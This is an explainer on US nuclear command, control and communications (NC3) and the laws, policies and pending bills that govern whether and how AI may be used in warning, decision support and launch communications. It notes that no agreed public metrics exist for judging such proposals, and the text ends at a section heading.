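# How to assess proposals to use AI in US nuclear command and control

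## Nuclear command and control, and where AI could enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures that the United States uses to warn of a nuclear attack, decide on the use of nuclear weapons and transmit orders. Only the President can order their use. The three nuclear forces, called the triad, are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, missiles aboard submarines, and bombers. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) operates these forces and oversees NC3.

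Much of the system dates from the Cold War. Its last significant upgrade was in the 1980s, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) is now replacing many parts of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an official estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 through 2034. Proposals to use artificial intelligence have come up during this modernisation.

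### The always/never requirement and the five functions

NC3 must meet a standard called "always/never". When the President orders a launch, the forces must always be able to carry it out, whatever damage the network has suffered. No weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without the President's authority. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) calls the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

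Preventing forged orders from succeeding conflicts with ensuring that genuine ones do. An extra authentication check, for example, makes a forged order less likely to succeed but adds a point at which a genuine order can fail. Any change to NC3, with or without AI, can shift that balance, so a gain on one side can't be judged without checking the other. NC3 also has to support a decision to stop shooting. General Anthony Cotton, who commanded STRATCOM until December 2025, said in a November 2024 speech that the purpose of NC3 is knowing when to shoot, knowing that the order is authentic and knowing when to stop (quoted in Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*).

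The Department of Defense divides the work into five functions:

- situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on friendly and adversary forces and on events of interest, from sensors, field commanders, secret intelligence and open sources;
- planning: writing and revising the plans for the use of nuclear weapons and other forces;
- decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons;
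- force direction: putting into effect decisions to execute, terminate or disable, and preventing unauthorised use;
- force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces so that they are ready.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the executive branch's periodic statement of US nuclear policy, words the list differently. In Hays's version, the first function is "detection, warning, and attack characterization" and the third is "presidential decision-making conferencing". The wording can affect how a program is classified. A program that predicts where an adversary's submarines will go in peacetime plainly belongs to situation monitoring on the department's list, but one could argue that it falls outside warning under the Review's narrower wording.

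### One warning, from satellite to launch crew

Suppose an adversary launches an ICBM at the United States. The flight can take less than thirty minutes, and everything described below has to happen in that time for the President to respond before the warhead lands.

Within minutes of liftoff, satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect the heat of the missile's engines. Software identifies the launch, calculates the trajectory and passes the result to human operators for validation. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes this processing as rule-based AI. Once the engines burn out, the missile gives off much less heat, and ground-based radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom track it through the middle of its flight.

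The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system then combines the evidence to establish whether North America, US assets or US allies are under attack. It relies on "dual phenomenology", meaning that it draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. For example, sunlight on high cloud might look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it should not produce a radar echo on a ballistic path. A program that merged the two streams before any operator saw them would have to preserve that independence.

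All of this is situation monitoring. Decision-making begins when the assessment goes to the President and military leaders. The National Military Command Center, in the Pentagon, is the main hub that supports the President and the Secretary of Defense as they confer with senior officers. STRATCOM supplies the options. Planners prepare menus of such options beforehand, which is the planning function.

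If the President orders a strike, a command centre sends an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted directive with codes that allow the receiving crew to check that it is genuine. The message travels by radio links, satellites, and very low frequency signals that can reach submarines under water. If the ground centres are lost, crews aboard the Navy's E-6B aircraft can relay the message to submarines through a long trailing antenna, and can themselves send launch commands to the ICBMs. The launch crews authenticate the order and carry it out. This process is force direction, while force management includes the months of training and maintenance beforehand that made the crew competent and kept the missile working.

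People make the consequential judgements along this path: an operator validates the warning, the President decides whether to launch, and a crew turns the keys. But software sorts the evidence before the operator or the President sees it, so a promise to keep AI out of the launch decision would leave most possible uses of AI unrestricted.

The functions would also be less distinct in practice than they are on paper. Cortino and Murphy expect them to blur in a crisis, when leaders have little time and must try to reconcile conflicting inputs. Saltini and colleagues see a technical overlap as well, because a single predictive tool could feed into warning, decision support and targeting at once. Assessing such a tool only as a warning aid would miss its role in the other two functions.

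### A system of systems, partly replaced

Officials and analysts call NC3 a "system of systems" because its parts are themselves complete systems, which different services bought at different times for different purposes. Cortino and Murphy group these parts into early warning systems, facilities, communication links and command posts. NC3 grew programme by programme, without a single overall design, and people often call it a "patchwork". Most of the parts also serve conventional forces, so an engineer who changes one for a non-nuclear purpose may also alter the nuclear system.

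Published counts of the parts of nuclear command and control differ. The May edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gave 204 systems and the August edition gave 250, both presenting the number as what "some estimate". Cortino and Murphy write of over 250 components. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the report of an expert workshop held that February, gives over 200 "programs of record", or established acquisition programmes. These different units account for some of the spread. The rise from 204 to 250 within one summer seems more likely to reflect a change in what was counted than new hardware. For assessing AI proposals, the exact number matters less than the lack of a settled public inventory against which to check where a given tool would sit and what else it would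 affect.

Modernisation is uneven across these parts:

- Warning satellites: the Space Force is developing four new infrared satellites, Next-Gen OPIR, to replace the present six, and the contractor moved the first launch to 2026. Two more, for polar orbits, should begin launching in 2028.
- Ground software: a programme named FORGE is to overhaul the ground systems that receive the new satellites' data and to improve how they combine it.
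- Communications: the Evolved Strategic SATCOM satellites are eventually to take over from the present hardened constellation.
- Airborne command posts: the Air Force expects the successor to the E-4B, the flying command centre for the President and the Secretary of Defense, in the mid to late 2030s.

Replacing the E-6B is an untidy process. Cortino and Murphy expect the new E-130J to replace it in the late 2020s, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the Navy is extending the E-6B's life to fiscal year 2038 and that the E-130J will take over only the relay to submarines. The airborne command post mission needs a separate successor, for which the Air Force announced an industry day in December 2025.

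The age of the equipment limits what AI can do in NC3 for now. According to Hays, many components rely on analogue technology and are only now moving to digital designs. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought that much of the US system was not modern enough to support AI in operations straight away. They saw this as an opportunity for designers to decide where AI belongs before the new systems' designs are fixed. Admiral Richard Correll, who took over STRATCOM in December 2025, told its Deterrence Symposium in August 2026 that present decisions on requirements, timelines and resources will serve the country for 50 to 70 years (Salem 2026, *STRATCOM*).

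### Four kinds of software under one name

Much of the confusion about AI in NC3 comes from how broad the term "AI" is. The workshop used the definition of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the US government, which defines AI as the ability of a computer to do tasks that have traditionally required human intelligence. This covers both decades-old missile-tracking programs and recent chatbots. It helps to distinguish four kinds of AI because they fail in different ways. The uses given here are illustrations, and the United States is publicly known to do only the first.

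Rule-based software follows conditions that people wrote down. For example, a program flags a launch if an infrared source is bright enough, lasts long enough and moves like a rocket. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can find the rule that produced it. Mishra and Reiner observe that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent and verifiable.

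Machine learning replaces the written conditions of a rule-based program with patterns learned from examples. The result may be a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, or a predictor. In NC3, a classifier might help tell warheads from decoys, and a predictor might use maintenance records to estimate when a transmitter will fail. A trained classifier can be as repeatable as a rule-based program, but engineers lose the readable rule, and with it a simple way to know how the program will handle an input unlike anything in its training data.

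Generative models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce new text, images or other material. One might condense several hundred intelligence reports into a page for the officers who brief the President. The typical error is a fluent sentence that the reports do not support, which a reader with only four minutes is unlikely to catch. Workshop participants worried about such errors and their influence on human judgement.

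AI agents pursue a goal through a series of actions, choosing each step themselves and using other software. One plausible use in NC3 is network defence, where an agent would watch for intrusions and cut off compromised machines. Another is routing, where Saltini and colleagues argue that AI could move command information through whatever pathways survive an attack, faster than people can. An agent's mistakes change the system directly. If it isolates the wrong relay, a genuine order may not get through, which would be a failure on the "always" side even though the agent had no role in a launch decision.

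Real products mix these kinds of AI. An agent may call a classifier and then have a generative model write up the result. A reviewer can therefore learn very little about what they would need to test from a proposal's label, such as "AI for early warning".

### What the United States uses now

The public evidence points mostly to the oldest kind of AI, which is rule-based. The workshop report places existing AI mainly in early warning and signals processing, and describes "classic", rule-based AI that combines data from several command centres for tactical warning. According to the report, the United States is probably exploring some machine learning, but it is unclear whether generative AI is under consideration. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, still described the early-warning systems as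 semi-automated and discussed AI's help in processing, verifying and presenting warning data as a future possibility.

The clearest public example of something newer is Pathfinder, a tool at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that warns of attack on the continent. Mishra and Reiner list it under machine learning. It combines data, previously held in separate systems, from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. NORAD says this has let operators assess threats faster. Mishra and Reiner's account, which draws on NORAD's own reports and a 2021 trade-press article, establishes that the tool exists and what it is for, but doesn't independently confirm the benefit.

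These sources are outsiders' summaries of a largely classified system, not official inventories. Their agreement makes them somewhat more credible. Generative models and agents don't appear in the public record, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has tried them.

### What officials intend

Official language about AI has changed faster than the known systems. Mishra and Reiner point out that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly. By November 2024, Cotton was praising AI's ability to process large streams of surveillance data quickly and give commanders a single picture. He went further in his written statement to Congress in March 2025, saying that STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a presidential decision. He also wrote of opportunities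 to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which implies that wider adoption still lay ahead.

The public record is thinner under Correll. In March 2026, STRATCOM's NC3 Enterprise Center invited businesses, universities and other non-federal research bodies to join an NC3 Innovation Alliance based on a cooperative research and development agreement, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. The center asked for "innovative technologies", which could include AI but could equally mean other technology, such as better antennas. AI proposals may reach NC3 through the alliance, but the invitation doesn't show that STRATCOM plans to adopt them.

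Correll's speeches of August 2026 need similar care. At the Deterrence Symposium he listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current tasks, alongside the modernisation of NC3. In Salem's account these are separate tasks, with no indication that the AI would be part of NC3. At an intelligence conference the same month he did connect AI with the time available for decisions, but he was describing a threat from adversaries. Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) quotes him as saying that they could use frontier AI in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks". That threat might become an argument for using AI in US warning systems, though Correll is not reported to have made it.

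Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense. Work continued in some areas, such as NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions.

Saltini and colleagues had reached a different view in July 2025, when they thought it highly likely that cutting-edge AI was already being integrated. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, or with its laboratories. This is weak evidence, because the laboratories do weapons research and do not run the warning and command network, and Anthropic's project evaluated its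 model's capabilities and risks in the nuclear domain. The two assessments also conflict less than they seem to, since some integration could be going on even if it is a low priority.

Their forecast of where AI would go is more persuasive, though it is also an inference, drawn from STRATCOM's priorities, hints in official documents and the work of research centres. They expect AI to be used first for strategic warning and decision support, with targeting as a secondary use. In warning, AI would combine data from many sensors to confirm threats sooner and reduce false positives. Someone would have to test these performance claims against other ways of getting the same result, but the experts at the February 2025 workshop knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for doing so.

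## What US law and policy require of such proposals

On 27 February 2025, the Federation of American Scientists held a workshop in Washington in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, which also paid for it. The 30 participants came from the executive and legislative branches, universities, think tanks and funding bodies. The federation published the results in June 2025. The central finding was that there was "no known US agreed guidance or metrics" for assessing possible uses of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), or for comparing those uses with non-AI or doctrinal changes that could achieve similar or better results.

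The same publication elsewhere makes a weaker and a stronger version of this claim. The weaker is that no process or metrics were known to be in place, "at least to the attendees". The stronger, in the introduction, is that no government guidance existed "to manage or constrain" future uses of AI in NC3. The stronger version was an overstatement even in 2025. A statute that the federation itself quotes addressed AI and nuclear safeguards, and a White House framework then in force prohibited one use of AI in nuclear decisions. Both were constraints, at least on paper, but neither gave officials a way to judge a particular proposal.

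The meeting was unclassified, so an official who knew of a secret test standard for warning software could not have mentioned it. The finding is therefore weak evidence about what STRATCOM does internally. It is better evidence about guidance that people outside a small cleared group can use. Such guidance matters because a company can't design a product to a standard it has never seen, and a congressional committee can't hold the department to one. The word "agreed" also limits the finding, because a programme office may have criteria of its own that no other office accepts.

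Anyone can check the part of the finding that concerns published laws and policies by reading each one and judging how much it would help a reviewer assess a proposal.

### Four kinds of rule

The rules on AI in NC3 do different jobs, and official documents often mix them:

- A principle states a value or aim that a system must respect, without fixing which acts would breach it.
- A prohibition names an act that nobody may carry out, whatever the benefit.
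- A review procedure sets out who must examine a proposal, at what stage and on what evidence.
- A metric is a defined quantity, with a stated way of measuring it, on which a reviewer can compare two options.

Suppose a company offers software that merges infrared and radar data into a single picture for the warning crew. If the only rule is a principle that AI must support human judgement, both the company and its critics can claim to be following it. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons wouldn't cover the software, because it only combines and displays data. A review procedure might require an under secretary to sign a test report before the crew could use the software, but would leave open how good the results had to be. With a metric, such as false alarms per year at a fixed rate of missed attacks, the under secretary could compare the software with a better radar. Someone would still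 have to decide what number is acceptable, because measurement can't determine how much risk to accept.

### The rules in force when the workshop met

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. General Cotton used much the same wording in his 2025 statement to Congress. The principle is fairly broad, because including "informing" extends it beyond launch to warning and briefing. But the Review doesn't list the actions that count as critical. An operator who approves every machine assessment without looking at the sensor data is still formally in the loop, and how to measure whether human control is real is a separate problem. The commitment is also one administration's policy, which a later administration can drop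 without Congress's approval.

Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual defence policy act, makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The policy covers the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a presidential decision requires positive human actions.

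The last of these comes closest to a prohibition. A system that would launch unless somebody vetoed it would clearly breach it, because human action would be needed only to stop the launch. The rest is much harder to apply. For example, an AI agent that routes launch orders might get more genuine orders through overall but occasionally cut off a working relay. Whether that compromises a safeguard depends on how large each effect is and how much degradation counts as a compromise. Section 1638 doesn't settle either question, and the policy sentence assigns the decision to no one.

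In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the section, called it the first US law on AI in nuclear weapons systems and wrote that it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while keeping human judgement over critical decisions. The policy sentence, however, does not mention early warning. If it permits AI there, it does so only by not prohibiting it, which gives a reviewer no criteria for assessing an early-warning proposal.

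Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, last updated in January 2023, sets out a review procedure. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), describes the steps. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. The same officials must approve it again before it goes into operation, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act requires the department to tell Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

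The directive covers autonomous weapons, usually defined as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Warning software, programs that summarize intelligence reports and agents that guard networks don't do this, so the directive doesn't apply to most of the uses that are likely to come first in NC3. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this principle concerns the firing of a weapon more than the evidence behind the decision to fire.

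National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, filled part of this gap. Its accompanying framework for AI in the national security agencies prohibited using AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing presidential decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This turned the Posture Review's principle into a prohibition but did not define "critical" any more clearly. The framework also required agencies to assess risks and run tests before putting AI to uses it classed as high-impact, but it set no error rates or other thresholds for NC3.

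### Orders to write a framework

Congress came closer to asking for metrics in the FY2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025. Section 1533 directs the Secretary of Defense to set up a team from several parts of the department to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the framework is to cover performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI.

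Basumallik and colleagues add that the team must set different levels of assessment according to "ultimate use case-based risk" and create a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses. If the team did this well, NC3 would be an obvious candidate for the highest level. The team includes the chief AI officers of the combatant commands, including STRATCOM, so someone who knows the nuclear mission could argue for assessing NC3 at that level.

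But section 1533 orders the development of a review procedure and metrics without providing either. Congress set no performance thresholds and did not define terms such as "governance structures". The team has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework, and the department has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems.

The definition of a major system could exclude consequential AI tools in NC3. It covers only systems that at least 500 people in the department use in a year, and excludes those used only for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems, in highly consequential settings, may have few users. A nuclear decision-support tool that prepared the President's options, for example, might serve one command centre and a handful of senior officers. It would then be exempt from the compulsory assessment, while a widely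 used program for drafting routine correspondence would have to undergo it. The team's separate guidelines for evaluating future models might still cover such a tool, depending on how the team writes them.

Section 1535 requires the department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, under the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee must propose a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI, with guardrails to maintain appropriate human decision-making, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It could address NC3, since its remit includes the effects of advanced AI on the department's networks and operational commands. But it has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June 2026 that the department had set it up.

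Section 1512 requires a security and governance policy for all AI and machine-learning systems the department uses, covering risks such as data poisoning (corruption of the data a model learns from) and unauthorised access. The Congressional Research Service's summary mentions no minimum number of users, so the policy should also apply to NC3 tools below the 500-user threshold. However, the policy deals with security, and a secure warning program can still raise false alarms.

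Section 1509 concerns Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the department's effort to link sensors and forces across the services. Congress limited funding for it until the Secretary provides a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress. Congress could place a similar condition on funding for AI in NC3. No such condition appears in either summary of the act's AI provisions, though both are selective.

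### What Memorandum 11 removed and ordered

President Trump changed the executive branch's rules on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its main aim is to speed up the adoption of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to test them. It mentions neither nuclear weapons nor NC3.

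It does affect them, because it rescinds and replaces Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The 2024 framework was part of that guidance, so its ban on removing the human from nuclear decisions went with it. This did not authorise AI to launch anything. Section 1638 still applies, and the new memorandum insists on the constitutional chain of command. But the executive branch no longer has a published AI policy that makes the human in the loop a matter of prohibition in nuclear decisions. Four documents still to come could restore the ban or put something more useful in its place:

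- a new version of Directive 3000.09, due from the Secretary of Defense within 90 days, or by 3 September 2026, with a further review every year;
- a policy for governing AI in national security systems, due by the same date from the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget office;
- a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, also due by 3 September;
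- standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI, due within 120 days, or by 3 October, from the Secretary of Defense, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence.

No new Directive 3000.09 seems to have appeared by early December 2026, three months after its deadline. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's latest plans for autonomous systems and does not mention a new directive. This is weak evidence, since the memo Vincent obtained is about creating a new drone command. Congress may know more than the public, because the FY2024 defence act requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

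It is unclear whether the other documents exist in final form. The annex is deliberately secret. The testing methods could also be finished but not public, because the White House asked for them at "appropriate classification levels" and for publication only "where appropriate". Either might contain an NC3 standard, but nobody without access to them can confirm that or rule it out. The workshop participants were in much the same position.

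Of the four, the testing methods matter most for the finding because they are the most likely source of metrics. The memorandum defines some of the qualities they should test. Reliability is the ability of a system "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. To turn these definitions into metrics, someone must specify the conditions, the measure and the procedure. For missile warning, the conditions would have to include attacks that have never taken place.

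One published rule affects how engineers may build such systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a department-wide instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Because the instruction covers software written with AI, it could apply to a rule-based tracking program that contains no AI. It does not address whether a warning centre should use a finished AI product.

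However, in a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik and colleagues). He also instructed the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). If a vendor can't restrict uses by contract, only the law and the department's own policies limit AI in NC3. Section 1638 is the law that directly addresses the subject, and an official who wants to move fast can interpret its phrase "should not compromise" permissively.

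### Three texts before Congress

Three proposals from the summer of 2026 would add to these rules. They differ mainly in how much of the process from warning to launch they cover.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the FY2027 defence act contains the narrowest nuclear clause. Liang reports that it would bar the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Officials already promise not to use AI this way, but the ban would still have a purpose, because some outside analysts have argued for delegating launch decisions to automated systems and a statute is harder to reverse than a posture review. The clause would rule out very few of the proposals likely to reach STRATCOM. A program that merged warning data, ranked targets or drafted the President's options would remain lawful under this clause, because a person would still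 decide whether to launch.

The committee's text goes further on autonomous weapons and military AI in general. It would write into law the review that Directive 3000.09 already requires, require that operators be able to intervene or take manual control, and set criteria for testing. The department's independent testing office would have to ensure that systems work as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee's text would also create a repository of AI incidents, which reviewers could later use as evidence. As with the directive, the effect on NC3 would depend largely on whether software that is not part of a weapon counts as a covered system.

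Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would also restrict AI in NC3's planning function, which the committee's draft does not cover. Section 6 forbids the department to use AI to choose nuclear targets, or for the "execution" of a nuclear launch or detonation. A program that chose targets from a list would breach the section, but it is unclear whether one that searched satellite images for missile launchers and passed the results to a human planner would do so. It is also unclear whether "execution" covers the agent that routes launch orders, which does not decide whether to launch but helps to carry out the decision.

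The bill's more original contribution is a review procedure. Section 3 would create a class of "high-consequence" applications, which the department could not use in operations until a senior official approved them in writing. The official would have to rank at least as high as an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Before approval, the department would have to complete, as appropriate to the application:

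- realistic testing, including under adversarial conditions where feasible, and a legal and policy review;
- documentation of the intended missions, known limitations, failure modes and assumptions;
- procedures for operators to override or shut down the system, and fallback arrangements in case it fails;
- logging, continuous monitoring after deployment, and suitable training and doctrine.

The armed services committees would normally receive notice 15 days before the first deployment of a category of application. In extraordinary circumstances the Secretary could instead notify them up to 48 hours afterwards.

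For the software that merges infrared and radar data, these requirements would produce most of the documentation a reviewer would want. They include testing "sufficient to assess" performance and reliability, but they don't set a level the system must reach or require a comparison with another way of meeting the need.

The other gap is that the bill's sections do not fully match. Section 2 gives "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications" as an example of a high-consequence application. But the only NC3 category that section 3 says the Secretary must designate is AI for nuclear target selection, launch or detonation. A warning tool could still qualify under another heading, such as a risk of "strategic surprise", but the Secretary would have some room to argue that it did not. Section 6 prohibits every use in the NC3 category outright, so the review would have nothing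 to approve there.

The House text is the least prescriptive of the three. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the committee version would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* mentions a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, along with a framework to deploy AI models faster on the department's shared platforms. None of these accounts mentions a nuclear clause. Under this version, the department would still set most of the rules for NC3.

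None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, with Democrats objecting to the overall level of spending and to military action involving Iran. Committee staff still started negotiating a common text in September. In mid-November, the law firm Holland & Knight thought a final act was still likely but expected no floor vote before December (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

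The firm did not list the nuclear clause among the main disputes, so the clause may survive or disappear without much public argument. Gillibrand's bill has less time, because it would lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. She would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where her party controls both chambers.

### Whether the finding still holds

The table sorts instruments by the kind of rule they contain. "Order" means the instrument requires officials to write a rule of that kind.

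| Instrument | Kind of rule | Reach into NC3 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review (2022) | Principle | Informing and executing presidential decisions | Policy statement of the Biden administration |
| FY2025 act, section 1638 | Principle | Nuclear safeguards, including validation of orders | In force |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Principle, review procedure | Weapon systems only | Replacement overdue |
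| Framework under Memorandum 25 (2024) | Prohibition, review procedure | Removing the human from nuclear decisions | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| FY2026 act, section 1533 | Order for a review procedure and metrics | Unspecified; may miss tools with few users | Framework due June 2027 |
| FY2026 act, section 1535 | Order for a policy | Unspecified | Report due January 2027 |
| Memorandum 11 (2026) | Principles; order for procedures and test methods | Unspecified; the annex is classified | In force; follow-up documents unclear |
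| Senate committee text, FY2027 | Prohibition, review procedure | AI decisions to launch or detonate | In negotiation |
| Gillibrand's bill | Prohibition, review procedure | Nuclear targeting and launch; possibly all NC3 | Not enacted |
| House text, FY2027 | Order for a policy | No nuclear clause reported | In negotiation |

Stated carefully, the 2025 finding still holds for the public record. No instrument in force supplies a metric for judging AI in NC3. The older nuclear surety certification is also a review procedure, but it covers nuclear safety and security generally and does not replace agreed measures of an AI tool's benefits and risks. There are fewer published prohibitions than when the workshop met, because the framework under Memorandum 25 is no longer in force and Congress has not yet replaced its nuclear clause.

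Agreed metrics are somewhat more likely now than in February 2025, because a statute has since required the department to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The testing methods under Memorandum 11 could arrive before the framework, and may already exist in classified form. Either could supply metrics for NC3 if it covers nuclear uses of AI and the small groups of people who would rely on it.

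As far as the published texts and summaries show, none of these AI rules, in force or pending, would require anyone to compare an AI proposal with alternatives such as a better radar, a different alert level or a change in launch policy.

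## Why no common framework has emerged

The evidence is strongest for two of the possible reasons why the United States lacks agreed metrics for AI in NC3: responsibility is divided among many offices, and the department's two existing ways of reviewing such software assess different things. Official pressure to adopt AI quickly came too late to have caused this lack, but it may be helping to prolong it.

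### Divided responsibility

No single office both runs the nuclear mission and knows how to test AI. STRATCOM has been the single operational commander for NC3 since a 2018 review, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the military services buy most of the equipment. Defense News (2017) reported that one Air Force office oversaw roughly 70% of the Pentagon's NC3 funding. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is responsible for testing AI across the Pentagon, and the National Nuclear Security Administration is responsible for the warheads. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, points out that the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the defence and energy departments settle requirements for the arsenal, includes no AI office.

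Suppose a company offers a classifier that tells warheads from decoys. The Space Force might buy it, the AI office would know how to test it, and STRATCOM would know what a mistake could lead to. Each could reasonably expect one of the others to write the acceptance criteria.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a more general version of this problem. In *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2018), it reported that the department had not updated its NC3 oversight guidance to reflect changes in responsibilities, or set out how the oversight groups should work together. The department agreed to fix both and issued a new NC3 directive in May 2023. GAO's two recommendations, which do not concern AI, are still listed as open, but GAO last updated their status in November 2023.

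Divided responsibility can't fully explain the lack of a common framework, because the Defense Department has written common rules across the same divisions before. Its nuclear surety standards, meant to prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, apply to every service that handles nuclear weapons.

### Secrecy

In January 2014, GAO briefed congressional staff on NC3 modernisation. The public version, *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, is a short summary which notes that further details remain classified. Such secrecy limits who can help write criteria. An AI researcher without a clearance can't find out which sensor errors matter most, and an outside statistician can't check a claimed error rate.

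But secrecy better explains why outsiders can't see a framework than why none exists, since people with clearances could write one in secret. The subject doesn't require complete secrecy either. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a 60-page manual with no restrictions on its release, sets out what software must do before the Air Force trusts it to arm or launch a nuclear weapon. An AI framework could likewise have public methods while its sensitive data and thresholds stay classified.

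### Two small expert communities

Pranay Vaddi was senior director for arms control on the National Security Council under President Biden. He said on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI* that he couldn't keep up with AI specialists when they discussed what AI can do for his own field, and that the same was true of many people in nuclear policy who now work on AI. Another guest, Chris McGuire, moved from nuclear arms control to technology policy. He recalled that Pentagon officials thought it was "weird" when he proposed in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions.

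These are two people's impressions, and the communities do meet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes an April 2025 exercise with more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society. The institute's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* describes the next stage of that project, which adds four working groups of technical, policy, military and ethics experts.

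A shortage of people who know both AI and nuclear command and control is probably a bigger obstacle to agreeing on metrics than to agreeing on principles. Officials can agree that a human must stay in the loop without knowing how a classifier works. But to set an acceptable error rate for a classifier, they need to know how it fails and how its errors would affect a warning centre.

### Old equipment and routine updates

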